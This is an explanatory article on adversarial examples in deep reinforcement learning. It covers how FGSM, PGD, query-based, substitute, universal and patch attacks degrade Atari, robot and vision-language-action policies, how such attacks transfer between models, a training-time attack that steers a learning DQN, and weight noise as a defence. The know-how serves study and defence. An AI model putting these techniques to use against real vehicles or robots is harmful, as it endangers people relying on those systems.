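# Adversarial examples in deep reinforcement learning: whether they can be eliminated, and how attacks transfer

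## Adversarial perturbations of a policy's observations, and what eliminating them would mean

Deep reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a neural network to make a sequence of decisions, such as which way to move a paddle, how hard to drive a robot's joint, or when to change lanes. The network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. After training, it maps the agent's observations to actions, and this map is the agent's *policy*. An *adversarial example* is an observation that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the policy chooses a worse action. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

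Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) then showed that they also exist for policies that play Atari games. Many defences have followed, but Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) judge in *RoAd-RL*, a library and benchmark for such attacks and defences, that none is universally effective. Whether anyone could remove the weakness altogether, rather than reduce it, is a separate question, and answering it requires a definition of "remove".

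### States, returns and the two kinds of training

A reinforcement learning problem usually takes the form of a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. At each time step t the agent takes an action a_t, collects a reward r_t, and the process moves on. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

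G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Much of the work on attacks uses the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. For each available action the network estimates a Q-value, meaning the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally ever after. The true Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

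Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ],

and training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides, with the network's own earlier estimates standing in on the right. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. Its input is a stack of the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. A single frame would not do, because it hides velocity (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for stacking): a still from Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going.

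Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher returns more probable. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are policy-gradient methods. The difference from a DQN matters to an attacker only because a DQN chooses actions deterministically, which causes a technical problem with gradients. A simple fix is described below.

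### One time step under attack

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write the threat model compactly. Let s_t be the true state and o_t the observation that the sensors produce from it. Then

o′_t = o_t + δ_t, with every entry of δ_t between −ε and +ε
a_t = π(o′_t)
s_{t+1} ~ P(· | s_t, a_t)

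At step t, the environment produces a state, and the attacker alters the policy's observation of it by δ_t, within a *perturbation budget* ε. The policy π chooses an action based on the altered observation, but the environment applies that action to the true state, which the attacker has not changed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setting and gives the example of a car with a wrong GPS reading. The car's route would be sensible from the location in the reading, but it runs into a wall from the car's actual location.

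*Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) assumes an attacker who can change the pixels of an Atari frame but not the score, and who cannot influence the network or its reward function. The attacker must also act before the game's next state reaches the agent, by predicting that state or delaying its delivery. However, an attack on the DQN's full input allows more freedom than tampering with each camera image once, because it perturbs all four stacked frames afresh at every decision. The same frame can therefore reach the agent with four different perturbations over four consecutive decisions.

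Attacking a policy differs from attacking an image classifier, where every picture has a correct label and the attack succeeds when the output stops matching it. The frames of a Pong game don't come labelled with the correct action. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the policy is good at its task and use its top-ranked action as the label. But changing that action doesn't necessarily hurt the policy's performance. When the ball is at the far end of the court, the paddle can move the wrong way for a while without losing a point.

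An attack harms a policy by lowering its return, which depends on the whole episode. Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback on an action may come only after thousands of time steps. A bad action also moves the agent into a different true state, where the attacker can perturb its observation again, so errors can compound. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal adversary as the one that leaves the policy with the lowest expected discounted return from every state. This need not be the adversary that changes the most actions. Return can also miss some damage. Fan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which controllers trained to respect safety limits broke them under attack with no fall in task reward, so in such systems safety violations need to be counted separately.

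### Computing a perturbation

The standard tool is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means computing how its loss J changes with the weights. FGSM computes how J changes with the input x instead, and moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

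η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for its output. For a policy, Huang and colleagues take J to be the cross-entropy between y and a distribution that puts all its probability on the policy's most probable action, a*. J therefore equals −log π(a* | x), and increasing it makes a* less probable.

A DQN breaks this recipe, because it simply outputs the action with the largest Q-value. A very small change to the pixels almost never alters which Q-value is largest, so the loss is flat and its gradient is zero for almost every input. The remedy of Huang and colleagues is to pass the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities proportional to exp Q(x, a). The loss becomes

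J = log Σ_b exp Q(x, b) − Q(x, a*),

which changes smoothly with x, and its gradient points towards inputs where the rival actions gain on the favourite. They use the softmax only to craft the perturbation. While playing, the DQN still takes the top action.

Setting the budget requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. FGSM in its original form limits the largest change to any single input value (the ℓ∞ norm). Huang and colleagues also use the ℓ2 norm, which limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. They scale the three so that the same ε allows a comparable total change. For the DQN's 28,224 input values and ε = 1/255, the ℓ1 budget is about 111. An attacker could use nearly all of it by changing about 110 values from black to white and leaving the rest alone. In one of their Pong examples, the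 ℓ1 attack adds a fake ball below the real one.

FGSM takes one step and trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole of it. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_k, y)) )

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mohan and colleagues use ten steps of ε/10 by default. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the usual test for image classifiers. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered. From this they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they grant that the search may have missed isolated points with much higher loss. PGD on this loss has a further limitation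 when applied to a policy, because it looks for the worst perturbation of one decision, while the harm accumulates over an episode.

### Why many tiny changes make a large one

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the DQN's 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, and every weight has the same size m, with some positive and some negative. Let ε be 1/255, one grey level of an 8-bit image.

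FGSM moves each input in the direction of its weight's sign, so every input adds m/255 to the score, for a total shift of 28,224 × m/255 ≈ 111m. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 28,224 is 168, so the typical shift is 168 × m/255 ≈ 0.66m. FGSM therefore moves the score 168 times as far as a typical random perturbation of the same size in every pixel.

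Whether 111m is a lot depends on the score itself. If the weights' signs bear no relation to the picture and the pixel values have a root-mean-square of one half, the score is typically about 84m in size, and a change of one grey level per pixel can reverse it. (Trained weights do bear some relation to the picture, so this is only a sense of scale.)

The contrast with random noise also appears in real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with FGSM, and it got 89.4 per cent of the perturbed images wrong. Training on images with random noise of the same size lowered the error rate only to 86.2 per cent, while training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9 per cent.

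The linear explanation is incomplete, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that image networks are markedly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many small changes can still add up to a large effect when their signs match the gradient's, because this only requires the gradient to be reasonably accurate over a short distance.

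### What the attacker knows, and when the attack comes

In their plain form, FGSM and PGD are *white-box* attacks, because they need gradients, which the attacker computes from the target's architecture and weights. A *black-box* attacker lacks the weights, and may train a substitute policy on the same game, compute the perturbation on that, and rely on *transfer*, the success of a perturbation against a policy it was not computed on. Other black-box attackers query the target or use trial and error. Huang and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who knows everything about the target's training except the random starting weights and one who does not know the training algorithm either. In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) reserve "black-box" for attackers who can only query, and use "gray-box" for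 those who build a substitute from partial knowledge. Huang and colleagues, like Behzadan and Munir, use "black-box" in the wider sense.

Whether adversarial perturbations have been eliminated has to be judged in the white-box case, where the attacker knows the policy's weights, because keeping the weights secret makes a harmful perturbation harder to find but does not remove it.

Attacks also differ in when they occur. A *test-time* attack perturbs the observations of a trained policy without changing its weights, while a *training-time* attack perturbs the observations of a network that is still learning. Behzadan and Munir describe a training-time attack on DQN in which the attacker first trains a network on a reward function the attacker chose, then uses a replica of the target to craft observations that steer the target towards that network's policy. This changes the target's weights,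 so the damage remains after the perturbations stop. Whether a given policy has harmful perturbations is a question about test-time attacks.

### Mitigated, bounded, eliminated

Three claims about a defence are easy to confuse, and stating them exactly requires some notation. Let B(s) be the set of observations that the attacker may show in state s, such as all those within ε of the true observation. Let J(π, ν) be the expected return of policy π when the attacker follows a perturbation rule ν that stays within B. Let J₀ be a reference return, such as that of a good undefended policy with no attacker, and let τ be the tolerated loss. A perturbation rule ν is harmful to π if J(π, ν) < J₀ − τ.

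A defence has *mitigated* the weakness if the defended policy keeps more return than an undefended one under the attacks tested. If its return stays above J₀ − τ under all of them, those attacks have done no harm by the chosen standard, though other attacks in B might still do so. Behzadan and Munir use "mitigated" in the comparative sense. They attack with FGSM at 1/255 on three Atari games and report less severe damage than for an ordinary DQN.

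A policy's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it, and testing only with random noise can make a vulnerable policy look fairly robust. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks, all with the same budget, on one PPO policy for a simulated hopping robot. The policy earned a reward of about 3,168 when unattacked. Random noise reduced this by 8 per cent, to 2,915, and the strongest of the five attacks reduced it by 77 per cent, to 734.

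The harm is *bounded* if a proof, called a *certificate*, shows that J(π, ν) ≥ J₀ − c for some stated number c and every rule ν in B. A weaker kind of certificate covers single decisions, proving that no perturbation in B(s) changes the action in a given state s. Zhang and colleagues report the share of decisions for which they can prove this. A DQN that they had trained against PGD attacks scored a perfect 21 in Pong under ten-step PGD, even though the share of its decisions that they could certify was zero. They had therefore not ruled out harmful perturbations, but the zero doesn't show that any exist.

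The weakness is *eliminated*, for this B and this τ, if J(π, ν) ≥ J₀ − τ for every ν in B. Whether this condition holds does not depend on whether anyone has proved it. A certificate with c ≤ τ proves it, while one with a larger c leaves it undecided. A single attack in B that lowers J below J₀ − τ disproves it. Failed attacks cannot prove it unless they exhaust B, which is unusual.

Whether adversarial examples can be eliminated therefore depends on both B and τ. If ε is zero, any policy that collects J₀ meets the criterion. If B(s) contains every possible observation, the attacker can show the same picture throughout the game, so no policy does better than one that ignores its observations. Zhang and colleagues report that PGD at 1/255 lowers an ordinary DQN's score in Pong from +21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. With a tolerance τ of 42 points, even that policy would meet the criterion.

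Whether a policy has adversarial examples also depends on the return used as the reference. In a three-state toy problem from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker swaps observations so that the policy that is optimal without an attacker picks the wrong action in every state and earns nothing. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns something. The random policy therefore has no adversarial examples when the reference is its own unattacked return, but it falls short of the optimal policy's return even without an attacker.

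With J₀ fixed, the question is how small a τ any policy can achieve for a given B. The smallest achievable τ may rise as B grows but cannot fall, so an answer at one grey level per pixel does not settle the answer at two. Published results are rarely comparable enough to trace this relation because, as Mohan and colleagues complain, most studies use their own attack settings, budgets and measures of harm.

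## How a perturbation built on one policy works on another

A black-box attacker who relies on transfer begins by obtaining a substitute policy π′, with weights θ′, for the same task as the target π. This can mean training a policy from scratch in the same game or simulator, or recording the target's decisions and training a network to copy them. The attack then repeats three operations at every time step:

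a′ = the action that π′ ranks highest for o_t
δ_t = ε · sign(∇ₒ J(θ′, o_t, a′))
a_t = π(o_t + δ_t)

The substitute never plays during the attack. It receives each observation on its way to the target, and the attacker uses only its gradient.

### Why the two networks need not share weights

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data, and Huang and colleagues point out that the training algorithm, and even the random starting weights, affect which states it visits. Two policies for the same game could therefore rely on quite different features of the screen, which is a reason to expect a perturbation built on one to fail on the other.

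The linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues shows how little the two networks need to have in common. Take again a score with 28,224 inputs, weights of +m or −m, and a budget of one grey level. Suppose that the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's at a fraction p of the inputs. Each agreeing input adds m/255 to the shift in the target's score and each disagreeing input subtracts it, so the total shift is

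28,224 × (m/255) × (2p − 1) ≈ 111m × (2p − 1).

This is the white-box attack when p is 1, and it does no better on average than random noise when p is 0.5. At p = 0.55, where the networks disagree on 45% of the signs, the shift is about 11m, which is a tenth of the white-box effect but still 17 times the typical shift from random noise of the same size. The attacker can make up some of the difference with a larger ε.

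Real networks aren't linear, so how much they share has to be measured. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) did this for image and malware classifiers in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. FGSM produces one perturbation per input, but perturbations in other directions also raise the loss. To first order, a perturbation at an angle to the gradient achieves some fraction α of the effect of an equally long one along the gradient. They prove that the largest number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each achieve at least the fraction α is 1/α², rounded down (or the number of input dimensions, if that is smaller). An attacker who needs only a fifth of the maximum effect therefore has 25 perpendicular directions available. The more such directions each network has, the more likely some of them are to work on both.

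Tramèr and colleagues found on average about 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled a fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits, and about 25 of these also fooled a second such network. For two convolutional networks, the type that processes Atari frames, the averages were only about 15 and 2. The researchers also measured the distance between the networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the predicted class changes. Along an adversarial direction, the first digit network's boundary was 1.64 units from a typical image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. A perturbation slightly longer than necessary for the first network therefore tends to fool both.

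### Transfer between Atari policies

Huang and colleagues ran the first large test of transfer between policies. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random weights and kept at most three of those that performed within 80 per cent of the maximum score. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, they had only one policy left, so they could not test transfer within that algorithm. Each result is the target policy's average undiscounted return over ten episodes.

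When the attacker had full access to the policy's weights, FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this budget is about a quarter of one grey level. Saving the frame as an 8-bit image would erase the perturbation, so an attacker would have to add it to the network's input after that stage. Policies trained with DQN were more vulnerable than those trained with the other algorithms, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

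They then computed the perturbations on substitute policies, testing every pairing of the policies they had kept. Perturbations from a substitute trained with the target's algorithm lowered the return less than the white-box attack did, and those from a substitute trained with a different algorithm lowered it even less. In most games, though, even the latter lowered the return significantly, particularly at larger ε.

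Attacks with an ℓ1 budget were the exception: for most combinations of game and algorithm, they did nearly as much harm when transferred across algorithms as with full access to the target. This is probably because an ℓ1 attack can draw something like the fake ball in Pong. Any policy that has learned to follow the ball could respond to a second one, however its weights encode balls.

The attacker in this experiment had more advantages than the term "black-box" suggests. All three algorithms trained networks of the same architecture on identically processed frames, and the attacker could train in the target's own simulator. Huang and colleagues also did not compare the transferred perturbations with random noise of the same size. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) found that small uniform noise alone considerably lowers the scores of ordinary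 Atari agents. Some of the harm from the weaker transferred attacks may therefore come from adding any noise at all, rather than from the specific direction of the perturbation.

Attacks have also transferred across algorithms outside this experiment. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks built on policies trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, markedly reduce the returns of other algorithms too, but the attacker has to perturb observations more often.

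### An easier test, and an attack on training

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, measured transfer on individual decisions. They trained a DQN on their own version of Pong and sampled the network at regular intervals, each time perturbing 100 observations from the agent's memory of past play to make the network choose a different, randomly selected action. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which uses the derivatives of the outputs to pick the most influential pixels to change. More than 70 per cent of the perturbations from both methods also affected a second Q-network.

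This was an easy test of transfer because the second network had a similar architecture and learned from the same experience memory. The two networks differed mainly in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each policy had gathered its own experience. The 70 per cent figure also refers to individual network outputs, and a changed output in Pong often does not affect the score.

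However, the test conditions closely match those of the attack Behzadan and Munir had in mind, which targets a DQN while it is still learning. The training program uses an older copy of the network, Q̂, to compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and refreshes this copy at intervals. The attacker wants to corrupt Q̂'s estimates by perturbing the next state, s′.

The attacker knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often Q̂ is updated, but not the network's architecture or weights.

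Before the target starts learning, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the reversed game score to get a losing policy. The attacker also sets up a replica of the target with random weights. At each step, the attacker observes the transition and looks up the action the losing policy would take in the next state, s′. Using the replica, the attacker computes a perturbation of s′ that makes this action appear best, then trains the replica on the perturbed transition and passes the perturbed s′ to the target. If the perturbation transfers, the target's Q̂ also gives the losing action the highest value, and the target's next update builds on that mistake. The replica and the target learn from the same experience throughout, which made transfer easy in the earlier test.

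In the Pong experiment, the attacked agent's reward quickly fell below that of an undisturbed agent, and the attacked agent kept losing. This shows that the attack prevents successful learning. It is weaker evidence that the attacked agent adopted the attacker's policy, since an agent that had learned nothing would also lose.

### Transfer that works better in one direction

Attacks can transfer well from policy A to policy B but poorly from B to A. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a case of this asymmetry among controllers for simulated robots. The attack makes a single change to the robot's true state rather than its observation, shifting each coordinate it may alter by at most ε. It succeeds if the controller then breaks a safety rule, which for a one-legged hopping robot sets a minimum height and a maximum forward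 tilt.

For each controller, the researchers collected the perturbed states that made it fail, then started the robot's other controllers from the same states. For the hopper, 98 per cent of the states that caused the PPO controller to fail also caused the A2C controller to fail, but only 13 per cent of the states that caused A2C to fail had the same effect on PPO. Of the states that caused the TRPO controller to fail, 97 per cent also made A2C fail and 23 per cent made PPO fail.

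One possible explanation is that this kind of attack can leave a robot in a state from which no controller could recover. Xiong and colleagues note that this may happen when, for instance, the robot's momentum is already carrying it to the ground. Failures in such states transfer between any two policies. If PPO fails mostly in these states while A2C also fails in recoverable ones, PPO's failures will transfer to A2C but few of A2C's will transfer to PPO. Xiong and colleagues' results with random perturbations fit this explanation, with failures in 0.41 per cent of trials for PPO, 1.29 per cent for A2C and 1.71 per cent for TRPO. Their directed search fits it less well, because it found failures in 5.27 per cent of trials for PPO and only 2.18 per cent for A2C.

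The pattern also depends on the robot. For a four-legged robot, the states that made a DDPG-trained controller fail also made each of the other controllers fail more than 78 per cent of the time. Failures transferred less readily between controllers for HalfCheetah, a running robot. A transfer rate therefore describes a particular source, target and task, and the rate in one direction is a poor predictor of the rate in the other.

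### Substitutes from overheard signals

An attacker needs access to the target's simulator to train a substitute in it. Inkawhich and colleagues instead consider an attacker who cannot interact with the environment but can see and alter the frames on their way to the agent, and may also observe the agent's actions or rewards. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which decides how to drive.

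The type of network an attacker can train depends on what the attacker can observe. With frames and actions, the attacker can train an *imitator*, which predicts the agent's action. With frames and rewards, the attacker can train an *assessor*, which predicts the discounted future rewards. With frames alone, the attacker can train a *psychic*, which predicts the next frame. The psychic is useful because the agent's paddle or submarine appears in the frame, so predicting its movement requires the network to learn something about how the agent chooses actions. The assessor and the psychic don't output a top-ranked action to attack, so the attacker uses the network's own prediction plus a small constant as the label and computes the gradient from that.

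Inkawhich and colleagues tested these networks against DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They first trained the agents with random noise on the frames, so that any further damage would come from the direction of the perturbation. For comparison, they built a full substitute with the target's algorithm, architecture and environment. The imitator did about as much harm as the full substitute in all four games, even though its architecture differed from the target's. The assessor generally needed a larger budget to do as much harm. The psychic usually did less, but it roughly matched the full substitute in Breakout. The researchers attribute this to Breakout's predictability, since nothing there moves independently of the agent's play the way the opponent's paddle does in Pong.

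The psychic's success is hard to reconcile with the explanation from nearby decision boundaries, because the psychic outputs a picture and so has no boundaries between actions. Its input gradient can still have a similar pattern to the target's, and Inkawhich and colleagues argue that this is enough for a perturbation to transfer if the two networks learn related tasks. The linear calculation above supports their argument, because it depends only on whether the gradients' signs agree.

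They also found that a stronger white-box method does not necessarily transfer better. An iterated version of the fast gradient method, with momentum to steady its direction, was unimpressive compared with the one-step version. They attribute this to the many small steps, which tailor the perturbation to peculiarities of the substitute that the target does not have.

An attacker who can see both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. One network predicts the next frame for each possible action, the assessor estimates the value of each predicted frame, and the attacker perturbs the observation only when these values differ widely. This did much more damage than perturbing at random times, but less than timing the attack with a full substitute.

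### Queries and fixed perturbations

An attacker who can query the target may not need a substitute at all. Nudging input i up and down by a small amount h, and comparing the two losses, gives an estimate of one component of the gradient:

∂J/∂x_i ≈ [ J(x + h·e_i) − J(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h,

where e_i is 1 at input i and 0 everywhere else. For a DQN's 28,224 inputs, the full estimate takes 56,448 queries for a single decision. Nudging many inputs at once along random directions takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. The method also depends on what the target reveals. It works if the target returns its Q-values or action probabilities. If the target returns only the chosen action, a small nudge almost never changes the answer and the estimate is almost always zero.

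Xiong and colleagues searched for perturbations to their robots' states without gradients, using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the outcomes of earlier trials to choose the next one. For each state they attacked, they ran 10 random trials and 30 chosen using the model, and they needed to know only how close each run came to breaking the safety rule. So few trials are enough because the robots' states have at most a few dozen coordinates. For a humanoid robot, they still restricted the search to the nine most important coordinates, whereas a stack of Atari frames has about 3,000 times that many.

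A third approach removes the need to compute anything while the policy is running. A *universal* perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every observation, chosen to raise the average loss over many of them:

maximise E_o[ J(θ′, o + δ, a′(o)) ] over δ, with every entry between −ε and +ε.

A universal perturbation has to work on all frames, so it cannot exploit the details of any one, but the attacker does not need to see the current observation. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested universal perturbations on robot policies trained by *behaviour cloning*, which means copying demonstrations without any reward. The perturbations transferred between learning algorithms, but only to a limited extent on an easy lifting task, where most algorithms succeeded over 90 per cent of the time without an attack. Two of the algorithms, diffusion policy and VQ-BeT, generally withstood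 transferred attacks better than the rest, even on harder tasks. All the policies used the same type of image encoder, which may have helped the attacks transfer.

### Transfer rates in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the Atari experiment is in *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that train their policy using a learned model of their environment. It tests transfer among agents of one such family, Dreamer, on a simple simulated reaching task. The measure is roughly the share of the maximum score that the target fails to earn, averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.16. Perturbations computed on a variant called Dreamer-InfoNCE gave about 0.76 on the three other agents, compared with about 0.55 for those computed on the standard Dreamer. Perturbations aimed at the agent's value estimates, or at the randomness of its action choices, transferred better than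 those aimed at its model of the environment. The budgets are much larger than in the Atari work. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.16 is about 41 grey levels.

Most of the new measurements concern *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies typically learn from demonstrations, so the results bear on transfer between neural policies in general and only indirectly on reinforcement learning. The attack budget is also different, because the attacker places a *patch*, a visible printed pattern, in the scene. The patch is limited in size, but its pixels may take any colour.

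In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed an adversarial patch on the model OpenVLA-7B and tested it on OpenVLA-OFT, which other researchers derived from OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method. They ran the tests in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four families of manipulation tasks. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four families succeeded in 98.25 per cent of trials without the patch and 5.75 per cent with it. With patches made by earlier methods, it succeeded in 41 to 69 per cent. When the model used to compute the patch had been trained on recordings of real robots rather than on the benchmark's own tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 40.25 per cent of trials.

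They also attacked four versions of the target, each tuned on one family. The target's success rate fell to 3 per cent on the family that the substitute had also trained on, but only to between 43 and 66 per cent on the other three. Shared training data seems to help the attack transfer here, as it did in the early Pong test.

Lu and colleagues explain the transfer by features that the two models share. They fitted a linear map A from the substitute's internal image features to the target's, and it accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance. If the patch moves the substitute's features by Δz, and the part that A misses changes by at most ρ, then the target's features move by Δg, with

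‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ρ.

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction. The bound explains why a large shift in one model can force a shift in the other, but it is informative only if σ_min(A) is not close to zero and ρ is small. A good average fit guarantees neither condition. A shift in features also doesn't necessarily make the task fail. The experiments do support the emphasis on features. In one setting, removing the feature-shifting part of the attack raised the target's success rate from 61.5 to 85.75 per cent.

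OpenVLA-7B and OpenVLA-OFT are closely related. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between more distantly related models. They computed a patch on FastWAM, a *world action model*, which both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. They placed the patch, 25 centimetres square, under an object the robot had to handle, and tested it on two other world action models (LaWAM and Cosmos Policy) and two VLA models (OpenVLA-OFT and π₀). The table gives the percentage of successful trials, out of 400 for each entry, for one of their two versions of the patch.

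| Policy under attack | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (the substitute itself) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 |
| π₀ | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 |

The random patch, which serves as a control, accounts for more than half of the total loss in success rate on FastWAM, so much of the white-box result comes from placing an unfamiliar square under the object. On the other four policies, the random patch does much less harm, and most of the loss comes from the optimised pattern. With the optimised patch, π₀ has a lower success rate than FastWAM, even though Liu and colleagues computed the patch on FastWAM.

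The patch's position also matters a great deal. LaWAM succeeded in at least 81 per cent of trials with the same patch at one of three fixed places on the table, away from the objects. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch from the first to the second of two objects in a task, without recomputing it, the robots completed only 7 of 300 trials. In about 90 per cent of the failures, they had handled the first object correctly. Printed patches also disrupted a physical robot.

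Attacks still appear to transfer better when the substitute closely resembles the target. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the method of Lu and colleagues with FastWAM as the substitute, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 66.25 per cent. The original study used a relative of the target as the substitute, and the separately tuned versions averaged 43.5 per cent. The comparison is only rough because the two studies placed their patches differently.

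These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2017, because the early work counted changed decisions or lost game points under tiny perturbations, while the recent work counted failed tasks with a conspicuous object in view. They do show that attacks still transfer well between large policies with quite different designs. This is similar to the ℓ1 exception in Atari, where large changes to a few pixels transferred between algorithms with little loss of effect.

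### What blocking transfer would leave open

A defence could in principle make a policy so different from any substitute that perturbations built on the substitute have no effect on it. Adding noise to the network's weights is one candidate. Such a defence would be useful because many attackers have only a substitute to work with. Like keeping the weights secret, though, it would not remove the harmful perturbations. An attacker who obtained the weights could still compute these perturbations, and one who could query the policy could search for them. An attacker who could watch the policy act could train an imitator, which would be more like the target than an independently trained substitute.

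Tramèr and colleagues constructed a modified set of handwritten digits on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, although neither kind of model is robust to direct attack. They see this as encouraging because it suggests that defences against transferred attacks may be possible even for models that remain vulnerable to white-box ones. The result also means that a failure to transfer is not evidence that a policy has no adversarial examples.

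Conversely, a defence can hinder white-box gradient attacks but still let transferred ones through. When Tramèr and colleagues trained the second digit network on adversarial examples, the distance between its boundary and the undefended network's grew from 0.32 to 0.63 units. But their perturbations were 5 units long, more than twice the distance needed to cross both boundaries.

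## Noise in the network's weights as a defence

Reinforcement learning researchers first added noise to a network's weights to help agents explore, and only later tried it as a defence against attacks. An agent in training has to try actions whose value it does not yet know. An ordinary DQN does this by taking a random action in a small share of time steps, a rule called *ε-greedy* (here ε is a probability, not the attacker's budget). In *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017) replaced the random actions with noise in the weights. Their *NoisyNet* agent always takes its top-ranked action, but the ranking varies with the noise.

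### Weights drawn from a learned distribution

Each noisy weight has the form

w = μ + σ · z,

where z is a random number with mean zero, and training adjusts both μ and σ. The gradient for μ is the usual gradient for the weight, and the gradient for σ is the same quantity multiplied by z, so training can raise or lower the noise on each weight separately. Only the fully connected layers at the end of the network are noisy. The convolutional layers, which process the frames first, keep ordinary weights. During training, the DQN version draws new values of z before every action.

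To save computing time, the DQN version does not draw a separate z for every weight. For a layer with p inputs and q outputs, it draws one Gaussian number u_i per input and one v_j per output, and combines them:

z_ij = f(u_i) · f(v_j), with f(u) = sign(u) · √|u|.

This takes p + q random numbers instead of p × q.

Training starts with a lot of noise. The initial values of μ are spread evenly between −1/√p and +1/√p, and every σ starts at 0.5/√p, which is the average absolute size of μ. Fortunato and colleagues tracked the noise during training in five Atari games. It shrank in the last layer in all five, but in the layer before that it shrank only in Pong and Beam Rider and grew in the other three. A trained NoisyNet can therefore still be quite random, depending on the game, even though they point out that some noiseless network always minimises the training loss.

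NoisyNet worked well as an exploration method. It raised the DQN's median score across 57 Atari games from 83 to 123, where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player's score. Fortunato and colleagues could not say how much of this came from better exploration and how much from the noise's effect on optimisation.

### Two ways noise could protect a policy

Behzadan and Munir (2018) proposed NoisyNet as a defence and expected it to help in two ways. Better exploration might produce a policy that generalises better, so that a slightly altered frame is less likely to change the agent's action. The random weights might also differ enough from those in the attacker's copy of the network that perturbations computed on the copy no longer work.

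Noise in the weights may protect a policy by helping it generalise better or by making it differ from the attacker's copy. Better generalisation would still help if the policy's owner turned the noise off after training, or if the attacker could read the current weights at every step. The mismatch with the attacker's copy protects the policy only while the noise is on and the attacker cannot predict it.

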